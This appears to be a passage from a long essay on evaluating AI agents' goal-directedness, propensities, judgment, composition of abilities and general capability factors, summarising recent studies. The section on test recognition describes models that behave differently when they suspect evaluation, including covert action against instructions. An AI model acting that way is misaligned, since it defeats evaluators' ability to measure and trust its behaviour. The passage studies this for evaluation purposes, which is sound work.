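In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to detect mistakes of this kind by examining a model's internal activity. They studied GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI reasoning model, as it moved one square at a time through mazes towards a goal. The model could see the whole maze as text, so it didn't need to explore or remember anything.

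The model's moves became less accurate as the mazes grew larger and had more walls. Rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than to accidental features of the layout. It also handled intermediate goals, fetching the key when a locked door blocked the way and reaching the goal every time.

But the model tended to move towards keys even when they were useless. With the door removed, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one contained a useless key, it picked up the key 67% of the time and reached the goal slightly less often than in the same maze without a key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. A person would call this distraction, and a test with only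 one attractive object wouldn't have revealed it.

To recover the model's internal map of the maze, the researchers trained a small neural network, called a probe, to predict what was in each square from the model's internal activity. The probe was right about 70% of the time. It usually placed the model and the goal near their true positions, but located walls less precisely. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze would have been correct on the recovered map.

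This suggests that many of the model's mistakes came from a poor picture of the maze rather than a failure to pursue the goal. The evidence is weaker than the percentage implies, because the model has only four possible moves and often two are equally good, so some mistakes will match an inaccurate map by chance. The real maze also predicted the model's moves better overall than the decoded map did. About 87% of moves were correct for the real maze, compared with 82.5% for the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues think this is partly because they reduced a blurred picture of the goal's location to a single position.

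They also tried to change the model's behaviour by altering its internal activity. Changing a single layer had no effect, and only broad changes across all layers did. They therefore leave open whether the map they decoded causes the moves. If later work shows that it does, evaluators will be able to score a system on how well it pursues its goal given what it believes, which is closer to how people judge one another's will.

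### Scales for tendencies

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues built scales for propensities that have an upper limit as well as a lower one. These scales could in principle apply to persistence, since a manager can email the landlord too often as well as too rarely. The researchers wrote multiple-choice questions easy enough that a model's answers should depend on its tendencies rather than its abilities. Each question has one option that models with a strong tendency in one direction are likely to choose, another for models with the opposite tendency, and a third that neither should choose. Another language model uses a written guide to rate which range of tendencies, on a scale from −3 to +3, would lead to the right answer. The researchers then find the position on the scale that best explains a model's pattern of right and wrong answers.

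To test the scales, researchers instructed twelve models to lean one way or the other, at seven levels. The measured tendency usually followed the instructions closely, with correlations of 0.9 or more for most combinations of model and scale. There were exceptions, such as Nemo, which hardly responded to instructions about introversion. Without instructions, one version of Llama 3.2 scored −2.79 for risk aversion, close to the most reckless end of the scale.

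These results show that the scales detect changes in behaviour, and that an operator can shift most of these tendencies by adding a sentence to a model's instructions. A score therefore describes a model under particular instructions and may not reflect a fixed character. If persistence is equally adjustable, a firm would need to test the system with the instructions it plans to use.

It is less clear how much the scores improve predictions about other tasks. The researchers trained a program to predict which questions a model would get right, and measured how often the program ranked a question the model got right above one the model got wrong. Guessing at random would score 0.5. On six existing benchmarks not designed to test propensities, adding propensities to information about the abilities each question required raised the program's result by 0.019 when it had never seen the benchmark.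 When it had seen questions from the same benchmarks, the gain was indistinguishable from zero. The researchers expect propensities to matter more in long tasks and social situations, but they haven't tested this.

The larger battery of 28 propensities by Romero and colleagues is at an earlier stage, because the paper checks the questions but doesn't use them to estimate any AI system's propensities. One language model wrote the questions, and another rated them without seeing the intended ranges. The rating matched the intended range exactly for 30.5% of questions and came within one level at both ends for 83.2%.

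Questionnaires would be cheaper than tests of behaviour, but they work badly for language models. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, compared 56 models with almost 21,000 people on a 300-question personality test. The test includes pairs of opposed statements, such as "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". Suppose answers run from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree), with 3 in the middle. If $F$ is the average answer to statements like the first and $R$ the average answer to statements like the second, then

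$$\text{trait} = 3 + \frac{F - R}{2}, \qquad \text{bias} = \frac{F + R}{2} - 3.$$

An anxious person might answer 4 and 2, which gives a trait score of 4 and no bias. A model that answers 4 to both gets a neutral trait score of 3 and a bias of 1, because it tends to agree with statements regardless of their content.

This kind of bias accounted for 81–90% of the differences between models, compared with 9–16% of the differences between people. It was smaller in the commercial models but didn't disappear. It can also distort tests of behaviour, since a model that prefers options labelled B will look reckless if B is always the gamble. A scale for persistence should therefore vary whether carrying on is option A or option B.

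In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) compared 25 models' self-ratings with the advice the models gave. They turned statements from psychological questionnaires into over 2,000 realistic dilemmas. All the models rated themselves in the lower half of a scale for impulsiveness, but most recommended the impulsive course more than half the time in dilemmas where human judges disagreed. A firm that wants to know how a system will behave therefore shouldn't rely on asking it.

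### When a system recognises the test

Even a good test of behaviour may mislead if the system can tell that it is a test. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may behave well because it thinks someone is watching, or badly because it thinks nothing in a simulation has real consequences.

Suppose a system rechecks old messages in 95% of the cases it takes for tests and 70% of the cases it takes for real work. If it recognises 60% of tests, it will recheck in

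$$0.6 \times 95\% + 0.4 \times 70\% = 85\%$$

of them. If it never mistakes real work for a test, the firm will see a rate of only 70%. Adding more test cases of the same kind would make the 85% more precise but no closer to the truth.

Models can often distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that simple probes could separate the two using the internal activity of all six models it examined. But a model may register the difference without acting on it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, argues that researchers need to specify which aspect of awareness they measured before drawing conclusions about safety.

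Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) describes experiments in which models could become less likely to act covertly against their instructions when they reasoned explicitly about being in a test. When researchers removed that reasoning, covert actions could increase. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study in which only five of 25 models showed a difference of more than one percentage point in how often they complied with requests, and another in which a model's remarks about being tested had little effect on what it did.

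One practical way to check whether a test is realistic is to count how often a model mentions that it may be in a test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares this rate in safety tests with the rate in ordinary use. A much higher rate in the tests would suggest that they were unrealistic. The two rates were similar for the Beam model, except in a test of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards). But the report acknowledges that a model may be aware that it could be in a test without mentioning it.

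When a system can recognise a test, its propensities are harder to measure than its capabilities. If it tries harder because it recognises a test of planning, the result is still a fair measure of how well it can plan, but the same extra effort in a test of persistence hides how persistent it usually is. Evaluators can make tests harder to recognise by building them from real work, including its dull messages and interruptions, and can compare the results with records of what the system does outside tests.

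### Knowing what one doesn't know

Judgment is harder to measure than persistence because there is often no agreed result to compare a decision with. Researchers therefore use proxies, and a common one is calibration, which is how well a system's confidence matches its accuracy. If a system is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. To measure this, researchers sort answers into groups by confidence and calculate

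$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_{g} \frac{n_g}{N}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_g - \text{confidence}_g\right|,$$

where $n_g$ is the number of answers in a group and $N$ is the total.

A system can have a low calibration error and still lack good judgment. Suppose two systems each answer 200 questions and get 130 right. One gives 65% confidence to every answer. The other gives 90% confidence to 100 answers, of which 90 are right, and 40% to the other 100, of which 40 are right. Both have a calibration error of zero, but only the second system's confidence helps a manager decide which answers to check.

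A system also has to act on its uncertainty. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues measure this on a scale of ultracrepidarianism, the tendency to give opinions on things one doesn't know. They tested models on 360 questions, each with a passage of text, and half of the questions had no answer in the passage. Models pushed towards caution could decline questions they were able to answer, while those pushed the other way could answer confidently when they should have declined.

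Tests like these show whether a system knows its limits when it is given a question, but not whether it would have thought of the question itself. The system in the office move could have been 95% confident about the date of the lift repair, and correct, yet still not have considered the lift when it booked the van.

### Forecasting real events

Forecasting tests have an advantage over most tests of judgment, which is that nobody knows the answers when the system takes the test. The builder can't get the scoring key wrong, and developers can't have trained the system on it. Once events have settled the question, researchers often score the forecast with the Brier score,

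$$(p - o)^2,$$

where $p$ is the forecast probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If the true probability is $q$, the expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The last term doesn't depend on the forecast, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. Exaggerating confidence or hedging worsens the expected score. The Brier score also distinguishes the two systems, which calibration error couldn't do. The system that always gives 65% scores 0.2275, and the more discriminating one scores better, at 0.165.

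ForecastBench is a benchmark of questions about future events. When it was introduced in 2024, expert human forecasters beat the best language model. Models have improved a great deal since then, so that result is a poor guide to how today's systems compare with people.

Even a system that forecast better than any person might lack judgment in other respects, because someone else chooses the questions and forecasting doesn't require the system to decide what to do. Suppose it forecasts an 80% chance that the lift will be ready on the day of a firm's move. If the lift isn't ready, an ordinary van booking wastes 2,000 dollars, so the expected loss is 400 dollars. A booking that the firm can cancel free of charge costs only 300 dollars extra, which makes it the better choice. The system could make an excellent forecast and never check whether such a booking was available.

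### Rationality and wisdom

The psychologist Keith Stanovich has argued that IQ tests leave out much of what people mean by good thinking. He and Richard West found that people with higher cognitive ability do better on some reasoning problems but are about as likely as anyone else to favour evidence for their own side of a dispute. Stanovich explains that intelligence tests measure how well people reason when they know they should, while rational thinking also requires them to notice when careful reasoning is called for and choose to do it. This difference resembles the distinction between capability and propensity, and it led Stanovich and his colleagues to develop separate tests of rationality.

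Such tests would be useful for AI systems, but the results might not mean what they mean for people. Many of the classic problems appear in textbooks and popular books, so a model may solve the familiar version but fail when the same problem appears in a client's email. The finding that IQ and rationality are separate is based on differences between people, and researchers would have to test whether it holds for models. Most of the problems also have a right answer under the rules of logic or probability, so they don't cover cases where people disagree about what matters.

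Taubenfeld and colleagues deal with such cases by asking ten people what they would recommend in each dilemma. When at least eight agreed, some leading models chose the opposite in 15–20% of cases. In one dilemma, someone sees a cheap trip to Iceland that will sell out in five minutes, but hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. All ten people advised waiting, but the model Grok 4 recommended booking at once.

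In another dilemma, a manager whose team fears layoffs is just as afraid and asks whether to admit it. Nine in ten people said to hide the fear, while Claude Sonnet 4 said to admit it. It is much less obvious here that the majority showed better judgment. The score measures agreement with ordinary opinion, which is good evidence of judgment about impulsive holidays but weaker evidence of judgment about leading a frightened team.

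When people were evenly divided, a typical model gave the same recommendation over 90% of the time. The researchers had told the models to commit to one course, so the models may still have been able to give the case for the other side. Anyone designing a test of judgment therefore has to decide whether a wise adviser should pick a side at all.

In *Imagining and Building Wise Machines* (2024), Samuel Johnson and colleagues describe wisdom as a set of strategies for problems that analytic methods can't solve. Some of these are rules of thumb for the problem itself. Others are metacognitive, such as recognising the limits of one's knowledge, considering other people's perspectives and adapting to the context, and they help a person decide which rule of thumb to trust. They think AI systems are especially weak at metacognition.

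On this view, an evaluator could examine how a system reached a decision as well as what it decided. For the office move, the evaluator might check whether the system asked the landlord how firm the date was, or found out which staff couldn't manage the stairs. Developers could easily train a system to add a modest sentence to every answer, so the evaluator should give credit for obtaining missing information and changing the plan, not for expressing humility. The test should also include moves where the system already knows everything important, because a system that consults everyone about every decision has poor judgment too.

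## Whether abilities add up when a task needs several at once

Suppose that the system in the office move recalls the date of the lift repair in 90% of trials. When someone gives it both dates, it also spots the conflict in 90% of trials. If success at one step has nothing to do with success at the other, it should manage both in

$$0.9 \times 0.9 = 81\%$$

of moves. A firm that gets a workable booking in 81% of moves may wish for more, but the two abilities have combined as well as anyone could expect. There is a composition gap only if the result falls below 81%. For a task with $n$ steps that succeed at rates $p_1, \dots, p_n$, the prediction is $p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n$.

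In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026) reviewed 27 papers on AI agents and concluded that failures compound nonlinearly as tasks get longer, and that success on sub-tasks doesn't reliably lead to success on the whole task. Both patterns would appear even if each step succeeded or failed independently of the others. A system with a 95% chance of completing each step would then finish about 60% of ten-step tasks and 8% of fifty-step tasks.

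The product rule assumes independence, which may be false. If the same confusing messages defeat both of the office system's steps, it could manage both in as many as 90% of moves. If different messages defeat each step, it could manage both in as few as 80%. In general, for two steps with success rates $p$ and $q$,

$$p + q - 1 \;\le\; P(\text{both}) \;\le\; \min(p, q).$$

When a task has two reliable steps, the range of possible overall success rates is narrow, so assuming the steps are independent hardly matters. For ten steps that each succeed 90% of the time, the product rule gives an overall success rate of 35%, but the actual rate could be anywhere from 0 to 90%.

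For short tasks, researchers can avoid the assumption by testing both steps separately on every question and counting how often a model gets both right. Ofir Press and colleagues did this for language models in 2022. They took the questions whose parts a model answered correctly, measured the fraction it got wrong when the parts were combined, and called this fraction the "compositionality gap". One of their questions asks for the capital of the second largest country in Africa by area, so the model has to identify the country and know its capital. Among the GPT-3 models they tested, accuracy rose faster with model size on single questions than on combined ones, so the gap did not shrink.

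### Common sense and arithmetic in one question

*AgentCoMa* (Alazraki, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark whose questions each need one step of common sense and one of arithmetic. In one question, someone is deep cleaning and wants to mop floors where possible. The kitchen is tiled and measures 3.5 by 4 metres, and the bedroom is carpeted and measures 4.5 by 5 metres. The model has to say how many square metres of floor to mop. The benchmark also tests each step separately, with one question about which floor can be mopped and another that names the floor and asks for its area.

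Alazraki and colleagues tested 61 openly available models on 180 questions and reported an average drop of nearly 30%. Unlike Press, they calculate the drop by subtracting a model's accuracy on all the combined questions from the share of questions on which it gets both steps right separately. The published scores for all 61 models average 71% for getting both steps right separately and 44% for the combined questions, a gap of 27 percentage points. For 16 models they chose as representative, the averages are 80% and 51%.

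Correlation between the steps can't explain this result, because all 16 models scored lower on the combined questions than $p + q - 1$, the lowest possible rate of getting both steps right if their accuracy on each step had stayed the same.

People showed no such drop. The researchers hired 45 people with a high-school education, who scored 83% on the combined questions without calculators. Different people answered the three versions of each question, so the result shows that combining the steps made the questions no harder for people in general, but it doesn't measure how well any one person combines them.

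The paper also has preliminary results for commercial models. In this table, the predicted score is the product of the two step scores, and all scores are percentages.

| | Common sense | Arithmetic | Predicted | Combined | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.1 | 83.9 | 68.0 | 33.3 | −34.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.9 | 96.1 | 90.2 | 73.3 | −16.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92 | 94 | 86.5 | 71 | −15.5 |
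| o1 | 80 | 84 | 67.2 | 60 | −7.2 |
| o3-mini | 88 | 88 | 77.4 | 72 | −5.4 |
| GPT-4.5 | 84 | 84 | 70.6 | 68 | −2.6 |
| GPT-4o | 72 | 76 | 54.7 | 68 | +13.3 |
| People | 84.4 | 89.4 | 75.5 | 82.8 | +7.3 |

Four of these models come from OpenAI (o1, o3-mini, GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o), and none of them has a convincing gap under the product rule. GPT-4o scored higher than predicted under that rule. But the researchers tested OpenAI's models on only 60 questions, which gives each score a margin of error of about 12 points. The sample may have been even smaller. Every OpenAI score is a multiple of 4%, as it would be with 25 questions, and a score of 76% isn't possible with 60.

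All these models date from 2025 or earlier. Alazraki and colleagues invite other researchers to add results to a public leaderboard, but in October 2025 it still listed only their own 16 entries. The benchmark therefore shows that many models of that period had a gap, but not whether the leading models of 2026 do.

### Why the combination fails

A combined question contains more information than a question about common sense alone, and irrelevant numbers can distract a model. Alazraki and colleagues tested this by adding the room measurements to the question about which floor can be mopped, and making the same kind of change to the other common-sense questions. The average score on the common-sense step across the 16 models fell from 88% to 81%. Using these lower scores in the product rule reduces the predicted average for the combined questions from about 80% to 73%. The gap between the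 predicted and actual averages then shrinks from 29 points to 22, so distraction probably accounts for about a quarter of the original gap.

The researchers favour the explanation that models treat the combined question as a maths problem. They traced which neurons contributed to the answers in two fairly small models. The neurons for combined questions overlapped substantially with those for arithmetic (39% in one model and 54% in the other) but little with those for common sense (3% and 10%). Another test suggested that questions mixing the two kinds of reasoning are rare in the models' training data. This evidence fits the explanation, but a model that skipped the common-sense step for any other reason might show the same pattern.

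The gap may also depend on which abilities a task combines. On MultiArith, where both steps are arithmetic, the same 16 models had an average gap of less than one point. On the questions by Press and colleagues, where both steps are factual, the models got both steps right separately 53% of the time and the combined question right 52% of the time. The models tended to miss both factual steps of the same questions, which is why it helps to count both steps on the same questions. They averaged 69% on each step, so the product rule gives only 48%, and the 52% would wrongly look like a gain from combining the steps.

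Some of the gap may come from models failing to notice that a step is necessary. The separate question "Which of the floors can be mopped?" tells the model that it has a choice to make, just as asking the office system about the lift told it that the lift mattered. To help models notice such steps, the researchers tried a prompt that encourages a model to break a problem into follow-up questions before answering, but the average gap shrank only from 29 points to 27. The model still had to think of the right follow-up question, so this isn't a clean test of how much of the gap comes from failing to notice a step.

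In at least one case the model attempted the step and still got it wrong. Llama 3.3 70B had to count medals for sports events with at least 20 active athletes. When the researchers asked only which events qualified, it correctly excluded basketball, because two teams of five make ten players. In the combined question it treated a basketball session as several matches with enough players between them, and it counted seven medals instead of three.

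### Chains of facts that a model knows

A model may fail a combined question because it knows one of the facts only shakily and happened to get it right when a tester asked for it alone. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Composition Collapse*, tried to rule this out with historical dates. Their test has three stages:

1. Ask for each fact in several wordings, and continue only if the model gives the right answer every time.
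2. Ask each sub-question alone, and continue only if the model gets them all right.
3. Ask a question that needs all the facts, such as putting four events in order, and record how often the model fails.

The study tested open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, on 390 questions that each combine two to eleven facts. Three of the models were about equally reliable on single facts, at 88% to 90%. On questions that required only two facts, Qwen3-8B failed none of the 17 it qualified for, Qwen2.5-7B failed 3 of 25, and DeepHermes failed 9 of 19. These samples are tiny, but chance alone would rarely produce a difference as large as the one between Qwen3-8B and DeepHermes.

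The three stages don't guarantee perfect knowledge, so the product rule still predicts some failures. If a model gets each qualifying fact right 95% of the time, it should fail about 19% of questions with four facts and 34% of those with eight. Qwen2.5-7B failed 70% and 81%, far more than imperfect knowledge would explain.

Not all of these failures were the model's fault. Yu and colleagues examined 251 apparent failures from all the models and attributed 28% to scoring or formatting. Some questions may also be faulty. They say that in one type of question only one of the listed events falls within a given period, but their example asks which event happened between 1918 and 1969 and lists both the Cuban Missile Crisis (1962) and the discovery of penicillin (1928).

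The standard prompt also told models to reason in one to four short sentences, which is very little space for sorting eight events. When the researchers let Qwen3-8B reason at length, it solved 23 of the 32 questions it had failed. Most of its failures therefore came from the limit on its reasoning, and a test that imposes such a limit will exaggerate the gap. A firm that needed the removal date would presumably let its system reason for longer.

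The researchers also gave Qwen2.5-7B all the facts in the prompt, using invented families and places it couldn't have known. It still failed most of the combined questions whose parts it had answered correctly. The paper puts the failure rate at 88.9%, though its figures for each question type add up to 28 failures out of 36, or 78%. At either rate, the model had trouble combining the facts even when it didn't have to remember them.

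The paper's best evidence comes from training Qwen2.5-7B on questions with two and four facts, rewarding it for correct final answers. The model's failure rate on four-fact questions fell from 70% to 25%, while its reliability on single facts changed by no more than three points. Testing only single facts would have missed nearly all of this improvement.

The model learned a fairly narrow skill. The same training reduced failures on eight-fact questions only from 81% to 74%. When the researchers trained another version for longer and included eight-fact questions, the rate fell to 36%. A defender of component tests could say that the model had lacked an ability to sort dates, which evaluators should add to the list. Evaluators would need more than a single score for sorting, though, because the model needed practice at each length.

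### A constant rate of failure

Researchers rarely know every step of a long task, so they can't multiply the steps' success rates, but they can measure how success declines as tasks get longer. METR, an evaluation organisation, records how long people take on each of its tasks and fits a curve showing how an AI system's chance of success changes with that time. A system's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. Its 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it succeeds 80% of the time.

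Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that a system has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time. Its chance of completing a task of length $t$ is then

$$P(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}},$$

where $T_{50}$ is the 50% horizon. This is the product rule applied to minutes instead of steps. If a system has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work and the same chance with Tuesday's, it has a 25% chance of completing both. The model also fixes the ratio between the two horizons:

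$$\frac{T_{80}}{T_{50}} = \frac{\ln 0.8}{\ln 0.5} \approx 0.322.$$

A constant failure rate would arise if a task consisted of many small subtasks, all necessary and each with an independent chance of failure. It would also suggest that systems are bad at recovering from mistakes, since a single failure ruins the whole task. The model does not require abilities to interfere with one another.

The prediction was roughly right for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its 50% horizon was 59 minutes, so its predicted 80% horizon was 19 minutes. METR measured 15, which Ord considered within the margin of error. The prediction was less accurate for other results. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa and colleagues at METR report 80% horizons that are 4 to 6 times shorter than the 50% horizons, compared with a predicted ratio of about 3. METR's older figures for Claude Opus 4.5 were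 much further off. Its 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, so its 80% horizon should have been about 93 minutes, but METR measured 27.

Opus 4.5 therefore completed fairly short tasks less often than a constant failure rate would imply, given how often it completed long ones. Results like this suggest that a system becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task. Ord accepted that conclusion in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and withdrew his earlier hypothesis.

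People depart from the constant rate even more. In METR's data, they completed about half of the tasks that take an hour and a half and more than 20% of those that take twelve hours. At a constant rate, they would have completed only 0.4% of the twelve-hour tasks. (Ord gives 6.25%, but he halves the success rate each time the length doubles, instead of for every extra hour and a half.) Ord suggests that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, an ability that testing each step separately would not show. He also warns that combining results from people of different ability could produce the same curve.

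### Long tasks or hard ones

A mixture of tasks can have the same effect as a mixture of people. Suppose half the tasks in a test are hard and half are easy. A system's chance of success halves with every 10 minutes of length on hard tasks, and with every 1,000 minutes on easy ones. The failure rate is constant within each task, but across the whole test the 50% horizon is about 49 minutes and the 80% horizon is about 7 minutes. Their ratio is 0.15, instead of the 0.322 that a single constant failure rate would give. The long tasks that the system completes are nearly all easy ones, so the failure rate appears to fall with length.

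*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves a general version of this point for the type of curve that METR fits. If the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon or less, a mixture of tasks with constant failure rates can produce exactly the same curve. Opus 4.5 meets this condition, since its 80% horizon of 27 minutes is less than a tenth of its 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. A failure rate that rises within each task could also produce the curve. We therefore can't tell from horizons alone whether a system's abilities work together better or worse as a task goes on.

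Running the same task several times helps show whether a system fails by chance or because of the task itself. Suppose a system completes half of all one-hour tasks. It will succeed twice in a row on a quarter of them if it has an even chance on every task, but on half of them if it always completes the same half and never completes the rest. METR's results look more like the second case. According to an analysis that Zhao cites, all runs of a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. Many failures therefore depend on which task the system gets, not on slips that could happen in any run.

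If the failure rate were constant within each task, succeeding four times on a one-hour task would be as hard as succeeding once on an equally difficult four-hour task. Requiring four successes should then shorten the 50% horizon by a factor of four. In another analysis that Zhao cites, it shortened by a factor of only about 2.3. Under Zhao's assumptions, this would mean the failure rate rises during a task, contrary to Ord's later conclusion.

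If a system gradually lost track of how its plans, memories and actions fit together, one might expect its failure rate to rise. But Zhao points out that tasks whose difficulty has little to do with how long people take could also produce this result. Runs that METR launches together may also share technical faults, which would make their outcomes agree more often. When Zhao compared only runs from different batches, the evidence for a rising rate remained for METR's five leading models in an earlier dataset. In a later dataset, the evidence depended on how METR had obtained the human times. Settling the question would require experiments that test the same task at several lengths.

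### When steady progress looks sudden

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, uses an exercise in which a system attacks a simulated company network in 32 steps. Results from a few runs can look dramatically different when the steps have barely changed. If the steps were independent and equally hard, a system that finished 3 of 10 runs would succeed at about

$$0.3^{1/32} \approx 96.3\%$$

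of steps, and one that finished 6 of 10 would succeed at about 98.4%. An improvement of two percentage points per step would double the number of completed attacks. These figures only give a sense of scale, since real steps differ in difficulty and ten runs are too few for a precise estimate. Three successes in ten are compatible with anything from about 92% to 99% per step.

| Success per step | 2 steps | 10 steps | 32 steps |
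|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 64% | 11% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 81% | 35% | 3% |
| 95% | 90% | 60% | 19% |
| 98% | 96% | 82% | 52% |
| 99% | 98% | 90% | 72% |

A developer who saw only the last column might think the system had suddenly acquired a new ability between 90% and 98%. A dispute about language models involves the same arithmetic. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described tasks on which small models did no better than chance while much larger ones did well, and called these abilities emergent. They meant that the abilities were absent in smaller models and hard to predict from them, whereas Wimsatt used the word for properties that depend on how parts are organised.

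In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that many of the jumps came from the scoring. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and a model gets credit only if every digit is right. If its accuracy on each digit rises from 50% to 90%, its score on the sum rises from 3% to 59%. If the model gets credit for each correct digit instead, its score improves steadily.

Later work suggests that scoring isn't the whole explanation. In 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models by how well they predicted text in training instead of by size. On some tasks, models performed at chance until their text prediction reached a certain level, and this threshold remained even with smoother scoring.

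Even when the product rule fully explains a jump in success on a whole task, the jump still matters to anyone affected by the outcome. A network's owner is in much more danger from a system that succeeds at 98% of an attack's steps than from one that succeeds at 90%. But a jump alone isn't evidence that a system has begun to integrate its abilities. To test for that, researchers would have to measure each model's success rate on the separate steps, calculate the expected improvement on the whole task, and check whether the actual improvement was larger.

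### Evidence of an integration failure

A firm that wants to know whether its system has trouble combining memory with planning could prepare 200 simulated moves, each with weeks of messages containing one important fact. It should test recall with all those messages present, because a test on a short document would overstate how well the system remembers in use. It should also give the system as much time to reason about the whole move as it gets in the separate tests of memory and planning.

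Suppose that, when asked about each separately, the system both recalls the fact and spots the conflict in 92% of the 200 moves. When asked only for a schedule, it produces a workable one in 60%. That 32-point gap is far too large to be chance. The firm would still need to check that the schedules didn't fail for other reasons, since planning a move involves more than these two steps. Everitt and colleagues addressed this problem in their block-building experiment by measuring every subtask and simulating how the errors would combine.

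The firm could then add one sentence to the request, telling the system to check earlier messages for anything that restricts the date. If success rises to about 90%, the system could combine the two abilities but didn't notice that it had to. Kwa and colleagues found a similar weakness in records of earlier agents, which struggled when they had to seek out relevant information themselves. If success stays at 60% even though the system now finds the fact every time, the system has trouble using the fact while planning.

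Repeating each move would help separate these faults from ordinary slips. If a system fails the same 80 moves every time, it probably has a problem with something those moves share, such as a restriction stated in a message about something else. A system that fails a different 80 each time may be able to do the task, but not reliably.

The firm's developer could also try to improve the combination directly, as Yu and colleagues did with historical dates. If training on whole moves raised the 60% while the scores for recall and for spotting conflicts stayed the same, the system would have improved at something neither score measures.

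## Whether scores on some tasks predict scores on others

Few firms will build 200 simulated office moves before they choose an AI system. Most will compare published scores for mathematics, coding and general knowledge, and hope that the system with the best scores is also the best at organising office moves. That hope is partly justified, because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. But this pattern has several possible causes, and some give much less reason than others to expect success on an unfamiliar task.

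### How researchers find a general factor

Researchers apply the same factor analysis to models that psychologists apply to people. With a single factor, a model's score on test $i$ is

$$x_i = \lambda_i g + e_i.$$

Here $x_i$ is how far the model scores above or below the average model on test $i$, in standard deviations, and $g$ is the model's position on the general factor. The loading $\lambda_i$ measures how strongly the test depends on that factor, and $e_i$ is the part of the score due to whatever affects only this test. The correlation between two tests is then the product of their loadings.

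Suppose that, across a large group of models, reading scores have a correlation of 0.72 with mathematics and 0.63 with coding, while mathematics and coding have a correlation of 0.56. Loadings of 0.9 for reading, 0.8 for mathematics and 0.7 for coding reproduce all three figures. The square of a loading is the share of that test's variance that the factor accounts for, so on average the factor accounts for

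$$\frac{0.81 + 0.64 + 0.49}{3} \approx 65\%$$

of the differences between models. Three tests usually allow an exact solution like this one. Twelve tests have 66 correlations and only twelve loadings, so a single factor may fit them badly.

### What the studies found

Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, took results for 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and removed near-copies until 591 remained. Their 12 tests all correlated positively with one another, with an average correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for mental tests in people. The general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance, compared with 40 to 50% in people.

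They had expected to find four narrower abilities below the general factor, in line with Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, but the data supported only one, which combined reading with knowledge. They caution that their tests were less varied than a full battery for humans and included nothing on spatial ability, which may have inflated the general factor. They call the general factor "artificial general ability" because they can't tell whether the models are intelligent or have only acquired expertise from training.

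Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) found more structure in an earlier and much smaller study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*. They analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next piece of text). Together the factors accounted for 82% of the variance. The statistical fit was poor, as they had expected with so few models. But models trained to follow instructions tended to do better on reasoning and worse on language modelling, which is hard to explain with a single ability.

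Two studies report stronger general factors. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found one factor behind ten popular benchmarks and concluded that many benchmarks measure the same thing. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) used principal component analysis, a related method that finds the weighted sum of scores with the most variance. The paper gives 0.42 as the lowest correlation between any two benchmarks, but it also reports a correlation of 0.04 between a coding test and a test of difficult general knowledge.

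| Study | Models | Tests | Variance accounted for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues, 2023 | 29 | 27 | 82% (three factors) |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% (one factor) |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% (one factor) |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 | 90% (one component) |

The percentages depend partly on the number of tests. If every pair of $n$ tests has the same correlation $r$, the first principal component accounts for

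$$\frac{1 + (n-1)r}{n}$$

of the variance. With a correlation of 0.5, that is 60% for five tests and 51% for 39. Even five completely unrelated tests would give 20%.

The choice of models also affects how well scores on some tasks predict scores on others, because many of the models that developers share are adapted from the same few base models and inherit their strengths. *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues, 2025) treats benchmark scores as weighted combinations of a few hidden abilities, and stresses that researchers must control for the base model to see how these abilities affect one another. It infers a causal order from general problem solving through following instructions to mathematical reasoning. If this order is right, improving a model's problem solving should also improve its mathematics,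 but practice in mathematics needn't improve its problem solving. Training models on one ability at a time would test this order more strongly than a statistical analysis of benchmark scores can.

### Epoch's index and what it leaves over

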